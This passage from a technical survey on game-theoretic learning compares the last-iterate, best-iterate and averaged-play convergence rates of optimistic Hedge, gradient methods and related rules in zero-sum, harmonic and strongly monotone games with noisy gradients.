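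The result for the squared Euclidean norm is surprising because optimistic gradient steps use the same norm and have a 1/√T guarantee. The projected and lazy versions differ at the boundary of the strategy set, where the projected version discards the part of a step that would leave the set, while the lazy version adds it to its running total.

In the example with δ = 0.01, optimistic gradient steps also need about 1,000 rounds to bring q back to 0.495, since left is still only 0.01 better than right. But p stays at exactly 1 during that time. It starts to fall as soon as bottom becomes better, and it has to fall by only 0.01. The second player overshoots by about 0.01 instead of 0.42, and play then spirals inward. With entropy, p never reaches the boundary, so mirror descent discards nothing and coincides with the lazy version.

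Cai and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. They ran this game with δ = 0.01 under optimistic gradient steps and under three optimistic rules that keep the full total, regularized by entropy, the logarithmic barrier and the squared norm respectively. Gradient steps converged quickly, while the gap under the other three rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. They had to simulate optimistic Hedge with 1,000 digits of precision because the probability of playing top came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1. Across three values of δ, the length of optimistic Hedge's slow middle stage was inversely proportional to δ.

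They also tried step sizes that adapt to the observed losses, as in the optimization method Adagrad. Each swing became smaller but took more rounds, and they conjecture that decreasing step sizes don't help, since a player who moves more slowly also takes longer to correct an old mistake. Their proof covers only constant step sizes.

Poker programs had shown a similar pattern before there was a theory for it. Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action, and the variant regret matching⁺ resets negative totals to zero. The two rules have similar regret guarantees, but regret matching⁺ performs much better in large games. Later work found that regret matching corresponds to follow-the-regularized-leader and regret matching⁺ to projected gradient descent.

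### Best, random and last iterates

In the table above, the gap was already 0.004 in round 130. Someone who could pick out the best round would do well with optimistic Hedge, even if the last round is poor. In their 2025 paper on the three kinds of iterate, Cai and colleagues made this precise for two-by-two games in which both players use both actions at equilibrium.

They first show that a randomly chosen iterate is also poor. In the hard game, the gap stays above a constant for a block of about 1/δ rounds, which ends within about log(1/δ)/δ rounds of the start. For any horizon T there is therefore a game in which the mean gap is at least of order 1/log T. In our calculation, the gap exceeds 0.1 in about two fifths of the first 5,100 rounds, and the fraction is nearly the same for δ = 0.001. The logarithm may therefore be an artifact of the proof, in which case the mean gap would have no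 bound that tends to zero.

The best iterate does have a uniform rate. One usually proves such a rate by bounding the mean gap, but the mean gap has no uniform rate here, so Cai and colleagues prove two bounds and combine them. Let δ now be the smallest equilibrium probability. In an initial phase, the best gap so far falls roughly like 1/t until it reaches 2δ. Over the whole run, the mean gap is at most of order T^(−1/4)δ^(−1/2), which is useful when δ is not too small. The smaller of the two bounds is at most of order T^(−1/6) for every δ.

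The second bound comes from dynamic regret, since the sum of the gaps over all rounds is exactly the two players' dynamic regret. Divide the run into blocks of B rounds. Within a block, the players' combined regret against fixed strategies is at most of order 1/δ. The best response may change during the block, which costs at most B times the total change in losses over it. Those changes sum to order √T over the run. Dynamic regret is therefore at most of order

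T/(Bδ) + B√T,

and B = T^(1/4)δ^(−1/2) makes this T^(3/4)δ^(−1/2). The argument works for any number of actions if the equilibrium uses all of them. Only the initial phase needs the two-by-two structure.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved the best-iterate rate to √(log T / T), again for two-by-two games with an interior equilibrium. These are the resulting worst-case guarantees for the duality gap:

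| Iterate | Optimistic gradient steps | Optimistic Hedge in two-by-two games |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1/√T | No bound that tends to zero |
| Random | 1/√T | No better than 1/log T |
| Best | 1/√T | √(log T / T) |

Strategies can have a small gap and still be far from equilibrium. For every horizon T, Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct a two-by-two game in which every iterate of optimistic Hedge up to round T is at least ⅓ from equilibrium in total variation distance. The best of those iterates has a gap of at most order √(log T / T). The researchers conjecture that this rate also holds with more actions, but nobody has proved any polynomial best-iterate rate for optimistic Hedge in larger games.

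### Playing the average

Players who want the fast convergence of optimistic Hedge's average strategies can also play those averages. They then see payoffs against their opponents' averaged strategies, but optimistic Hedge needs payoffs against the latest unaveraged ones. Cai and colleagues solve this problem with a short calculation in their 2025 reduction from last-iterate to average-iterate convergence.

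Each player runs a learning algorithm privately. In round t this inner algorithm proposes a strategy x_t, but the player uses the average x̄_t = (x_1 + … + x_t)/t. If everyone does this and payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies, the payoff vector that a player observes is the average of the vectors they would have seen against the proposals:

v̄_t = (v_1 + … + v_t)/t.

The player can therefore recover the latest one as

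v_t = t·v̄_t − (t − 1)·v̄_{t−1}

and pass it to the inner algorithm. Suppose an action's observed payoff is 0.045 in round 99 and 0.050 in round 100. Its payoff against the opponent's latest proposal must then be 100 × 0.050 − 99 × 0.045 = 0.545.

By induction, every inner algorithm receives the same payoffs as if the players had played the proposals, so it makes the same proposals. The last iterate of the new procedure is the average of the old procedure's iterates. No player needs to see the others' strategies or communicate with them.

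The reduction requires each player's payoff to be linear in their own strategy and jointly linear in the opponents' strategies. Two-player matrix games and polymatrix games meet this condition. A general three-player finite game does not, because its expected payoffs multiply two opponents' probabilities together. General convex-concave payoffs don't meet it either, although extragradient and optimistic gradient steps still converge for them.

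With optimistic Hedge as the inner algorithm, the total gap of the strategies played in round T of a zero-sum polymatrix game is at most

(log d_1 + … + log d_N)/(ηT), for η ≤ 1/(2(N − 1)).

For two players with d actions each, this anytime guarantee gives the same 4 log d / T bound as before, but now for the strategies played. It matches the 1/T rate of the accelerated optimistic gradient method and replaces a power of d with a logarithm. The gaps sum to order log d · log T, which also bounds each player's dynamic regret.

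In the hard game with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the second player's inner strategy still swings up to 92% left around round 5,100, and the inner profile then has a gap of 0.42. The profile actually played has a gap of at most 0.003. The inner algorithm keeps its full total and the average weights every past proposal equally, so the players forget nothing. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore broader than its theorem, which rules out fast rates for optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with constant steps but not for every rule with a long memory.

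Averaging makes players slow to react. In round 10,000, a new proposal can change the probability of an action by at most 0.0001. The recovered payoffs are also wrong if the other players do not follow the procedure. Cai and colleagues suggest that players track their own regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule once it exceeds order log T, which cannot happen if everyone follows the procedure.

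The reduction is also very sensitive to noise. If each observed payoff has independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the recovered payoff v_t has a standard deviation of about 1.4·t·s, because the calculation multiplies one observation by t and another by t − 1. An observation error of 0.01 in round 100 becomes an error of 1, as large as the range of payoffs.

Optimistic Hedge uses the total of the recovered payoffs, in which most of these errors cancel. The total up to round t is t·v̄_t, so its noise is t·s. If the players used the proposals directly and saw those payoffs with the same noise, the total would have noise of only √t·s. For s = 0.1 and t = 10,000, the noise is 1,000 instead of 10. With payoff-only feedback, Cai and colleagues therefore have the players repeat each profile many times to estimate its payoffs, which slows convergence considerably.

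### Linear rates beyond optimistic Hedge

Several results from 2026 extend linear last-iterate convergence to other games and other rules, though each still has constants that depend on the game.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies harmonic games, which are finite games in which the players' incentives to deviate balance out. In these games, one can give every action of every player a positive weight such that, at each combination of actions, the weighted gains and losses from all single-player deviations sum to zero. Equal weights work in matching pennies. For example, if both coins show heads, the first player would gain 2 by switching and the second would lose 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic. Harmonic games can also have many players and a gradient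 field that is not monotone, and their equilibria need not form a convex set.

The balance condition has an equivalent form that explains why these games behave like matching pennies. There are positive numbers m_i and an interior equilibrium w such that

Σ m_i⟨F_i(x), x_i − w_i⟩ = 0 for every profile x,

where F_i is player i's part of the gradient field. Continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader therefore keeps a weighted divergence from w constant. An ordinary discrete step raises it. The corresponding proximal point step lowers it, and optimistic and extragradient steps are close enough to that step to lower it too.

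They show that the divergence then falls at a linear rate for entropy, Tsallis and logarithmic-barrier regularizers. The game can have more than one equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. The theorem requires a regularity condition, which polymatrix games always satisfy, and a step size of at most 1/880. Without the optimistic correction, play in harmonic polymatrix games moves away from interior equilibria at a geometric rate as long as the divergence stays below any fixed level.

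Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, explain why the last iterate converges linearly in a form of regret matching with no step size to tune, as earlier experiments had found. Other versions can cycle forever, even in a three-by-three game. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive cumulative regret. Adding a new regret to a long vector of past regrets changes the proportions less than adding it to a short one, so the inverse of the vector's length acts as a step size.

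The version Li and Huang study takes a trial step in each round, as extragradient does. In that step it subtracts the same constant from every entry of the regret vector and sets negative entries to zero, with the constant chosen to keep the vector's length unchanged. The real step can still lengthen the vector, but they prove that its length rises to a finite limit, so the effective step size settles at a positive value. The last iterate then converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game.

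For the linear rate, they assume the equilibrium is unique. Near the equilibrium, the set of actions in use stops changing after one round. Subtracting the value of the game from the payoffs of those actions gives a matrix. If its largest singular value times the limiting step size is below 1, play converges linearly, at a rate they give explicitly. They tested this on 216 random games and could determine the limit numerically in 184, all of which met the condition. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000.

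One cannot check the condition before the run, because the limiting step size depends on the path of play. But near equilibrium, the squared length of the regret vector grows in each round by an amount proportional to the squared duality gap, which gives the players a useful measure of progress. In the small poker games Kuhn and Leduc, a similar quantity tracked the gap closely, and Li and Huang needed 126 and 64 times fewer of the computationally demanding best-response calculations than if they had monitored the gap in every round.

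A third rule, from *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026), keeps the entropy of Hedge. Each player first takes a trial Hedge step with a very large step size ξ, which puts almost all the probability on best responses. The player then takes the real step as in extragradient, with a small step size η.

With n actions per player and a uniform start, the divergence from equilibrium is at most 2 log n. Each round lowers the divergence by at least 2η² as long as the gap is above (4 log n + 6)η, so play must reach a gap below that level within (log n)/η² rounds, whatever the payoffs. For ten actions and a target gap of 0.1, this takes at most about 53,000 rounds. So entropy alone does not rule out a payoff-independent bound. However, this bound guarantees only that play reaches the target at some point, and η has to be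 chosen for the target in advance.

To get from there to the exact equilibrium, Fasoulakis and colleagues assume that it is unique and prove a second geometric rate, whose constants depend on how the update behaves near that point. The first phase requires ξ to be of order 1/η² and the second requires ηξ < 1, so the players must lower ξ when they get close to the equilibrium. Optimistic Hedge is simpler to tune, since Wei and colleagues allow any η up to ⅛ throughout.

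In experiments the look-ahead rule matched optimistic gradient steps and sometimes beat them. But like extragradient, it is not a no-regret rule if the trial steps count as rounds of play. Suppose the player who wants to match in matching pennies starts mostly on heads and the opponent mostly on tails. Both players' trial steps go to tails. The small real steps then return the players almost to where they began, and the first player keeps losing those rounds, though it would have won nearly all of them by always playing tails. Fasoulakis and colleagues choose the starting point so that this continues long enough for regret to grow in proportion to T.

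## Strongly monotone games with noisy gradients

Optimistic steps, extragradient and anchors are meant to counter rotation. In a strongly monotone game, the inward pull of the gradient field already does that, and when players see noisy gradients, the noise is the main source of error. Plain mirror descent with shrinking steps dampens the noise, and the strategies actually played approach the equilibrium at the best possible rate.

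In round t, the players observe a noisy gradient g_t with E[‖g_t‖²] ≤ G². The regularizer is Euclidean until the part on regularizers below.

### The last iterate at rate 1/T

The first section combined the one-step inequality with strong monotonicity to bound how much closer to the equilibrium x* a single gradient step brings play. The noise has mean zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the same bound holds in expectation. Writing a_t for the expected squared distance to x*, we get

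a_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2μη_t)a_t + η_t²G².

With a constant step this bound levels off at ηG²/(2μ), so the steps have to shrink. Setting η_t = 1/(μt) and multiplying both sides by t(t − 1) gives

t(t − 1)a_{t+1} ≤ (t − 1)(t − 2)a_t + G²/μ².

The left side is what the first term on the right becomes one round later, so the sum over rounds telescopes. That term is zero at t = 2, which leaves

a_T ≤ G²/(μ²(T − 1)).

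The bound does not depend on the starting point. If G and μ are both 1, play is typically within 0.01 of equilibrium after 10,000 rounds. Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*, state the theorem with steps 1/(μ(t + 1)) and the bound 4G²/(μ²T). They credit the rate to an earlier paper by Zhou and colleagues. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) shows that a version of mirror descent still has a near-optimal last-iterate rate when players observe only their payoffs.

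No method can improve on the order 1/T, even with one player. Suppose the player's loss is ½μ(x − m)² for an unknown number m. The observed gradient in round t is μ(x_t − m) + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t has variance σ². Whatever x_t the player chooses, each round gives one measurement of m with error ξ_t/μ. In general, no estimate of m from T such measurements can have a mean squared error below σ²/(μ²T).

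Gradient steps of length 1/(μt) reach exactly this limit, because the update simplifies to

x_{t+1} = (1 − 1/t)x_t + (1/t)(m − ξ_t/μ).

This is the formula for a running mean, so x_{t+1} is the average of the t measurements so far. The last iterate already averages out the noise, so averaging the strategies as well gains nothing.

### Averaging the same run

Let d_t be the expected squared distance from x_t to some fixed profile p. With the same steps, the one-step inequality rearranges to

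expected ⟨F(x_t), x_t − p⟩ ≤ ½μt(d_t − d_{t+1}) + G²/(2μt).

Summed over T rounds, the terms in d add up to at most ½μΣd_t. In a strongly monotone game each player's loss is μ-strongly convex in their own strategy. The regret in a round is therefore smaller than the linearized regret by at least ½μ times the squared distance to p, which cancels ½μΣd_t. The players' expected regrets against p therefore sum to at most

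(G²/(2μ))(1 + log T).

The same calculation bounds a single player's regret by order log T against an adversary who chooses μ-strongly convex losses, and this order is the best possible. Players who use these steps therefore get both low regret and fast convergence to equilibrium.

To bound averaged play, set p = x* and use μ‖x_t − x*‖² as a lower bound for the inner product. The squared distance of an average is at most the average of the squared distances, so

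expected ‖x̄_T − x*‖² ≤ G²(1 + log T)/(μ²T).

After 10,000 rounds, the bound for the time average is about ten times the bound for the last iterate. The extra factor comes from early rounds, since errors of order 1/t sum to order log T.

Giving later rounds more weight removes the logarithm. *A simpler approach to obtaining an O(1/t) convergence rate* (Lacoste-Julien, Schmidt and Bach, 2012) proves this for a single player minimizing a strongly convex function, with weights proportional to the round number. The proof also works for games because it needs only the one-step inequality and strong monotonicity. With step sizes 2/(μ(t + 1)) and weight t on round t, the sum telescopes again, and the expected squared distance of the weighted average from the equilibrium is at most 4G²/(μ²(T + 1)).

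Bounding the distance to equilibrium directly removes the logarithm that the regret argument gives for the uniform average. The root-mean-square distance of an average is at most the average of the iterates' root-mean-square distances, which are about G/(μ√t) in round t. These sum to about 2G√T/μ over T rounds, so the mean squared distance of the uniform average is at most about 4G²/(μ²T). Compared with the last iterate in the one-player example, the uniform average has about twice the mean squared error, and the weighted average from the same run has about a third more.

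### When players misjudge μ

The rate depends on a step size that contains μ. Suppose the players use c/t for some other constant c. The recursion becomes

a_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2μc/t)a_t + c²G²/t².

If c is above 1/(2μ), a_t still falls like 1/t, with a constant that approaches c²G²/(2μc − 1). *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) proves the 1/t rate for games under this condition. If c is below 1/(2μ), the old error shrinks too slowly and the bound falls only like t^(−2μc).

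Underestimating μ is therefore much less harmful than overestimating it. If the players underestimate μ by a factor of five, so that c = 5/μ, the constant in the long-run bound rises by a factor of about 2.8. If they overestimate it by a factor of five, the bound on the squared error falls like t^(−2/5), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about 316 times as many rounds.

Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, give a one-player example without noise. The player minimizes x²/10, which has μ = 0.2, using step sizes 1/t. Each round multiplies x by 1 − 1/(5t), so from x = 1 the error after t rounds is about 0.86·t^(−1/5). After a billion rounds it is still 0.014. With step sizes 5/t, which is 1/(μt), the player reaches the minimum in one step.

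In a game μ is harder to guess, because it depends on everyone's losses. Suppose two players have losses ½x₁² + 0.9x₁x₂ and ½x₂² + 0.9x₁x₂. Here μ = 0.1, because when x₁ = −x₂ the two terms in each player's gradient nearly cancel, and the full gradient is only 0.1 times as long as the distance from equilibrium. But each player can see that their own loss has curvature 1, and might reasonably take μ to be 1. With step sizes 1/t and exact gradients, players who start on the line x₁ = −x₂ have covered only 88% of the distance to equilibrium after a billion rounds.

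Jordan and colleagues' main application is a shop that orders a perishable good every day. The shop sees how much it sold but not how many customers it turned away, so it cannot calculate its loss. It can still form an unbiased gradient estimate, which is the purchase cost c if some stock is left over and c minus the selling price p if it sold out. Here μ is p times the lowest value of the demand density, which the shop does not know.

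### Longer steps and Polyak–Ruppert averaging

Steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t avoid the threshold. If η_t = t^(−α) with α between ½ and 1, then a_t is about η_tG²/(2μ) in the long run, for every positive μ. The last iterate converges more slowly, for example at rate t^(−3/4) instead of 1/t, but averaging the strategies restores the 1/t rate. This combination is called Polyak–Ruppert averaging, after two researchers who proposed it independently around 1990.

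To see why it works, suppose that there are no constraints and F is linear, so that F(x) = M(x − x*). The update is x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t(M(x_t − x*) + ξ_t). Solving for M(x_t − x*) and averaging over the rounds gives

M(x̄_T − x*) = −(1/T)Σξ_t + (1/T)Σ(x_t − x_{t+1})/η_t.

The first term is the average noise. Its expected squared size is at most σ²/T, where σ² now bounds the total noise variance across players. Summation by parts shows that the second term is typically of order √a_T/(Tη_T), or T^(α/2 − 1), which is smaller than T^(−1/2) for α < 1. Strong monotonicity implies ‖Mv‖ ≥ μ‖v‖ for every v, so the expected squared distance of averaged play from equilibrium is at most σ²/(μ²T) plus smaller terms, even though the players never used μ.

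If F is nonlinear with a Lipschitz Jacobian, replacing it with its linear approximation at x* adds an error in each round proportional to the squared distance to x*. These errors average to order T^(−α), which is again smaller than T^(−1/2) because α > ½. The argument covers strongly monotone games as well as minimization because it does not require F to be the gradient of a function.

Here is Nemirovski and colleagues' example again, now without constraints and with gradient noise of variance 1. Play starts at x = 1, and the errors are root-mean-square values after a million rounds.

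| Step size | Strategy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5/t, which is 1/(μt) | Last iterate | 0.005 |
| 1/t | Last iterate | 0.11 |
| t^(−3/4) | Last iterate | 0.009 |
| t^(−3/4) | Averaged play | 0.005 |

Averaging can help even when the players know μ. Consider the losses ½x₁² + kx₁x₂ and ½x₂² − kx₁x₂, for which μ = 1 and k sets the strength of the rotation. With steps c/t, the squared error of the last iterate approaches σ²/T at best, when c = 1. With longer steps, the squared error of averaged play approaches σ²/((1 + k²)T), which is a tenth as large when k = 3. At a given distance from equilibrium, rotation makes the gradients larger but not noisier, so the players can locate the equilibrium more precisely from the same number of observations, which reduces the error of averaged play but not that of the last iterate.

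Constraints can remove the advantage of averaging. Suppose a firm's equilibrium output is zero and its marginal profit there is also zero. Output can't go below zero, so the noise can only push it above equilibrium, and these errors don't cancel in the average. With step sizes t^(−α), the squared errors of averaged play and the last iterate are then both of order T^(−α).

Convergence is still slow when μ is small. With step sizes t^(−3/4), the influence of the starting point on the last iterate after T rounds shrinks like exp(−4μT^(1/4)). For μ = 0.01, about 2% of the initial distance remains after 100 million rounds.

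### Last iterates that adapt to μ

Players who care about the strategies they actually play can instead let the constant c in c/t grow slowly until it passes the threshold. In Jordan and colleagues' method, each player draws a number every round from a geometric distribution with mean log(T + 10). If M is the player's largest draw so far, the next step has length √(1 + M)/(t + 1). No player needs to know μ or the others' draws. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected value of a player's largest draw is at most about 94, so c ends up at around 10, which is enough if μ is above 0.05.

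If every player follows this rule, the last iterate's expected squared distance from the equilibrium is of order log³T/T. A single player facing strongly convex losses has regret of order log²T. Jordan and colleagues also considered restarting with a lower guess for μ whenever the number of rounds doubles, but the natural version of this gave them only a linear bound on regret.

The method requires the horizon T in advance, and its guarantee is weak for small μ. One term in the bound is the squared diameter of the strategy set times exp(1/(4μ² log(T + 10)))/T, so the bound is uninformative until log T exceeds about 1/(2μ). This threshold is about 150 rounds for μ = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for μ = 0.01.

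The recursion for a_t suggests a simpler rule with a similar effect, which is to use steps of length log(t + 1)/t. These steps eventually exceed c/t for every constant c, and they bring a_t down to order G² log t/(μt) once log t is well above 1/μ. The rule needs no random draws or fixed horizon, but it has the same weakness when μ is small.

The 2026 method by Ji and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the game as merely monotone. It solves a sequence of regularized problems, and after enough gradient samples its output has an expected squared residual of σ²/T, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by μ² bounds the expected squared distance to equilibrium by σ²/(μ²T), up to the same factors, which is nearly optimal. The analysis uses μ only in this last step. However, Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to compute solutions of variational inequalities, not as a rule for players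 in a repeated game. The method also requires F to be Lipschitz, which the bounds for plain gradient steps do not.

Jordan and colleagues define a broader class of games, based on exp-concave losses, but prove a convergence rate for it only for averaged play. A loss is exp-concave if exp(−α × loss) is concave for some α > 0, which allows it to be flat in some directions. When every player uses the online Newton step, which rescales each step using past gradients, the average converges at rate d log T/T, where d is the dimension. Using a version that doesn't require knowing the game's parameters adds another factor of log T to the rate.

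### How the regularizer changes the rate

With a Euclidean regularizer, the Bregman divergence D(x*, x) is half the squared distance, so the progress term μ‖x_t − x*‖² removes a fixed fraction of the divergence per unit of step size. With other regularizers, D(x*, x) can be much larger than the squared distance, and the progress term then removes a much smaller fraction.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2021), in *The Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Optimistic Mirror Descent in Stochastic Variational Inequalities*, measure this with the Legendre exponent. It is the smallest β in [0, 1) for which, for some constant κ and all x near x*,

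D(x*, x) ≤ ½κ‖x − x*‖^(2(1 − β)).

For entropy on a simplex, the divergence near x* is the total probability of the actions that x* does not use, plus terms of the order of the squared errors in the other probabilities. If every action has positive probability in equilibrium, only squared errors remain and β = 0. If the equilibrium leaves out an action, a 1% chance of playing it adds 0.01 to the divergence but only about 0.0001 to the squared distance, and β = ½. Tsallis entropies have exponents that depend on their parameter q. These are the resulting rates with noisy gradients:

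| Regularizer | Equilibrium | β | Best step size | Rate for D(x*, x_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Anywhere | 0 | 1/t | 1/t |
| Entropy | Interior | 0 | 1/t | 1/t |
| Tsallis, q = 3/2 | Boundary | ¼ | t^(−3/4) | t^(−3/4) |
| Entropy | Boundary | ½ | Nearly t^(−1/2) | Nearly t^(−1/2) |

Azizian and colleagues prove these rates for optimistic mirror descent near an equilibrium. The rates hold when play stays near the equilibrium, which is likely if it starts close enough and the parameters are suitable. The field only has to satisfy ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² in that neighbourhood, so the game as a whole need not be monotone. The rates in their simulations matched the predictions.

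Plain Hedge behaves similarly. In a small example, a player chooses between two actions, plays the first with probability x, and has loss ½x². The equilibrium is x = 0. When x is small, a Hedge step multiplies it by about exp(−η(x + ξ)), where ξ is the noise in the gradient. On average, log x therefore falls by only about ηx per round, which shrinks to zero as x does. Without noise, 1/x grows by about η per round, so x is roughly 1 divided by the sum of the step sizes.

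With steps 1/t, the step sizes sum to about log t, and a player who starts at x = ½ still uses the wrong action about 6% of the time after a million rounds. With steps 1/√t, the figure is about 0.05%. Azizian and colleagues call the corresponding drop in their guarantee, from nearly 1/√t to 1/log t, catastrophic, and warn against copying the 1/t schedule from Euclidean methods.

The rates in the table make entropy look worse than it is here, because the divergence is about x for entropy and ½x² for the Euclidean norm. For projected gradient steps with η_t = 1/t and noise of variance 1, the mean of x after a million rounds is about 0.0008, so Hedge with the right steps does at least as well. If the unused action were worse than the other by a fixed amount δ, Hedge would do better still, and with steps 1/√t the probability of that action would shrink roughly like exp(−2δ√t).

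### Co-coercive games

In a co-coercive game the progress term is at least λ‖F(x_t)‖², but this can be small even when play is far from every equilibrium. The distance to equilibrium therefore no longer contracts at a known rate, and the available bounds are on the squared residual ‖F(x_t)‖². These bounds apply to unconstrained gradient steps.

If the noise fades near equilibrium, the players can use a constant step size. Lin and colleagues assume that the noise variance in round t is at most τ_t‖F(x_t)‖². If τ_t falls like 1/√t, the expected squared residual of the last iterate is of order 1/√T. When the variance is only bounded, they use step sizes proportional to 1/√t and prove that the squared residual, averaged over the rounds, is of order log T/√T, but they give no rate for the last iterate.

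Chandak and colleagues proved the first such rate in April 2026. They even allow the variance of the noise to grow with ‖x_t‖². With steps of order t^(−b), for b between ½ and 1, they first add up the one-step inequality over all rounds. The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so

Σ η_t × (expected ‖F(x_t)‖²) ≤ C

for some constant C. Since the steps shrink, the average of the expected squared residuals over T rounds is at most C/(Tη_T), or order T^(b − 1). Taking b just above ½ makes this nearly T^(−1/2).

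With exact gradients the residual never rises, so the last residual is no larger than the average. Noise can raise it. Lin and colleagues bound the rise by σ²/(λη) per round, which grows as the steps shrink. Chandak and colleagues therefore keep a running average U_t of recent noise and analyze the point z_t = x_t − U_t instead of x_t. The expected squared size of U_t is of order η_t, so z_t stays close to x_t. The expected squared residual at z_t rises by at most order η_t² per round.

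Comparing the residual at z_T with those in all earlier rounds gives

(expected ‖F(z_T)‖²) × Ση_t ≤ C′(1 + Σ t^(1 − 3b)).

The sum on the right stays bounded if b > ⅔ and grows like log T if b = ⅔, while Ση_t grows like T^(1 − b). The best choice is b = ⅔, which gives the last iterate an expected squared residual of order (log T)/T^(1/3).

This upper bound may be far from tight. When all players' gradients come from one quadratic potential, we can analyze the iterates separately along each eigenvector of the potential's Hessian. With the same steps, the squared residual of the last iterate is then of order T^(−2/3). No matching lower bound is known for general co-coercive games, so the gap between the exponents ⅓ and ½ may come from the proof.

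The exponent ½ also does not describe averaged play. It comes from averaging the errors of the separate rounds, whereas averaging the strategies first lets the noise cancel. If F is linear, the identity behind Polyak–Ruppert averaging gives averaged play a squared residual of nearly 1/T for b just above ½. If F is nonlinear, the residual at the average strategy can differ from the average of F over the rounds, so this argument fails.

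## Constant step sizes under noise: where play spends its time

In a strongly monotone game, steps that shrink like 1/t bring the last iterate to equilibrium despite noisy gradients. Many programs use a fixed step because it is easier to tune and the effect of a bad start fades quickly. Play then keeps fluctuating around the equilibrium, and its long-run average is at or near the equilibrium. In games like matching pennies, noise instead drives play away from the equilibrium.

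### One player in one dimension

Let F(x) = x, so the equilibrium is 0, and let the noise ξ_t be independent across rounds with variance 1. The gradient step is

x_{t+1} = (1 − η)x_t − ηξ_t.

Each round multiplies the variance of x_t by (1 − η)² and adds η². These effects balance when the variance is η/(2 − η). For η = 0.1 that is about 0.053, so the player is typically about 0.23 from equilibrium, no matter how long play continues.

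With this fixed step, the identity behind Polyak–Ruppert averaging becomes

x̄_T = (x_1 − x_{T+1})/(ηT) − (1/T)Σξ_t.

The last term has variance 1/T, or 0.0001 after 10,000 rounds. The other term is small by then, because x_{T+1} stays near 0 and ηT is 1,000. Successive positions have a correlation of 0.9, so averaging over 10,000 rounds reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 526 independent draws from the long-run distribution. Dividing that distribution's variance, 0.053, by 526 also gives 0.0001.

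The table shows mean squared errors after 10,000 rounds for a player who starts at x = 1.

| Step size η | Last iterate | Averaged play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

Shrinking the step size improves the last iterate, but below some point it worsens the average, which still includes the iterates from the long approach from the starting point. With η = 0.001, the last iterate is about 20 times as accurate as the average.

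The same calculation works for any strongly monotone game with a linear gradient field and no constraints, if the step size η is small enough for play to remain stable. Averaged play then converges to the equilibrium for a fixed η.

### Bias that averaging cannot remove

In the long run the expected position stops changing, so the expected step is zero and F(x_t) averages to zero. If F is linear, it is also zero at the mean position, so the mean position must be the equilibrium. If F is nonlinear, the mean position can differ from the equilibrium.

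For example, F(x) = 2x + √(1 + x²) − 1 has slope 2 at the equilibrium 0, close to 1 far to the left and close to 3 far to the right. Play returns faster from the right than from the left, so it spends more time on the left. Near 0, F(x) is about 2x + ½x², so the long-run mean of x is about −¼ times the mean of x². With η = 0.1 and unit noise, that mean of x is about −0.007. After 10,000 rounds, the random error of averaged play is about 0.005. More rounds reduce this error but not the bias.

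*Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (Vlatakis Gkaragkounis, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyzes gradient steps and extragradient with fixed step sizes as Markov chains. It shows that the distribution of x_t converges geometrically to a unique stationary distribution under an assumption slightly weaker than strong monotonicity. The time average obeys a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem, so its random error around the stationary mean is of order 1/√T. In strongly monotone games, that mean is within O(η) of the equilibrium.

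The leading part of the bias is proportional to η, so Richardson–Romberg extrapolation can cancel it by combining two runs, one with step size η and the other with 2η. Twice the first run's average minus the second's has no bias of order η. According to *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal, 2026), the remaining bias is of order η^(3/2) under the paper's noise assumptions. When the noise comes from sampling a finite dataset, the paper combines extrapolation with random reshuffling, which uses every data point once per pass, and reduces the bias to order η³. Extrapolation is useful for computing an equilibrium, but the players don't play the extrapolated point.

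Constraints can cause a larger bias, as they do for the firm in the previous section whose equilibrium output is zero. If the player with F(x) = x can't go below 0, the long-run mean of x is about √(η/π) for small steps.

Noise that is correlated over time can bias the average even when the gradient field is linear. Suppose the slope of a firm's marginal profit fluctuates and tends to stay high or low for several rounds. The firm's output depends on recent slopes, so it is correlated with the current slope, and errors in the slope no longer cancel. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) finds a bias of order η in such linear updates and shows that extrapolation cancels its leading term.

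### Recurrence and concentration

Players may rarely be near equilibrium even when their average strategies are. *Multi-Agent Learning under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies how often they are near it under follow-the-regularized-leader with a fixed step size, first in continuous time and then in discrete time.

In the continuous-time model, Brownian motion disturbs the payoff gradients. For unconstrained gradient play this is

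dX = −F(X)dt + s dW,

where W is a Brownian motion and s is the noise level. Discrete gradient steps with noise of standard deviation σ per coordinate correspond roughly to s = σ√η.

The paper's simplest strongly monotone example has two players and F(x) = x. The mean squared distance from equilibrium approaches a limit s², and the long-run distribution is a Gaussian centred on the equilibrium. Play therefore spends about 63% of its time within distance s of equilibrium and 98% within 2s. If play starts at distance d, the expected time to come within distance r of equilibrium is at most (d² − r²)/(2(r² − s²)), for r between s and d.

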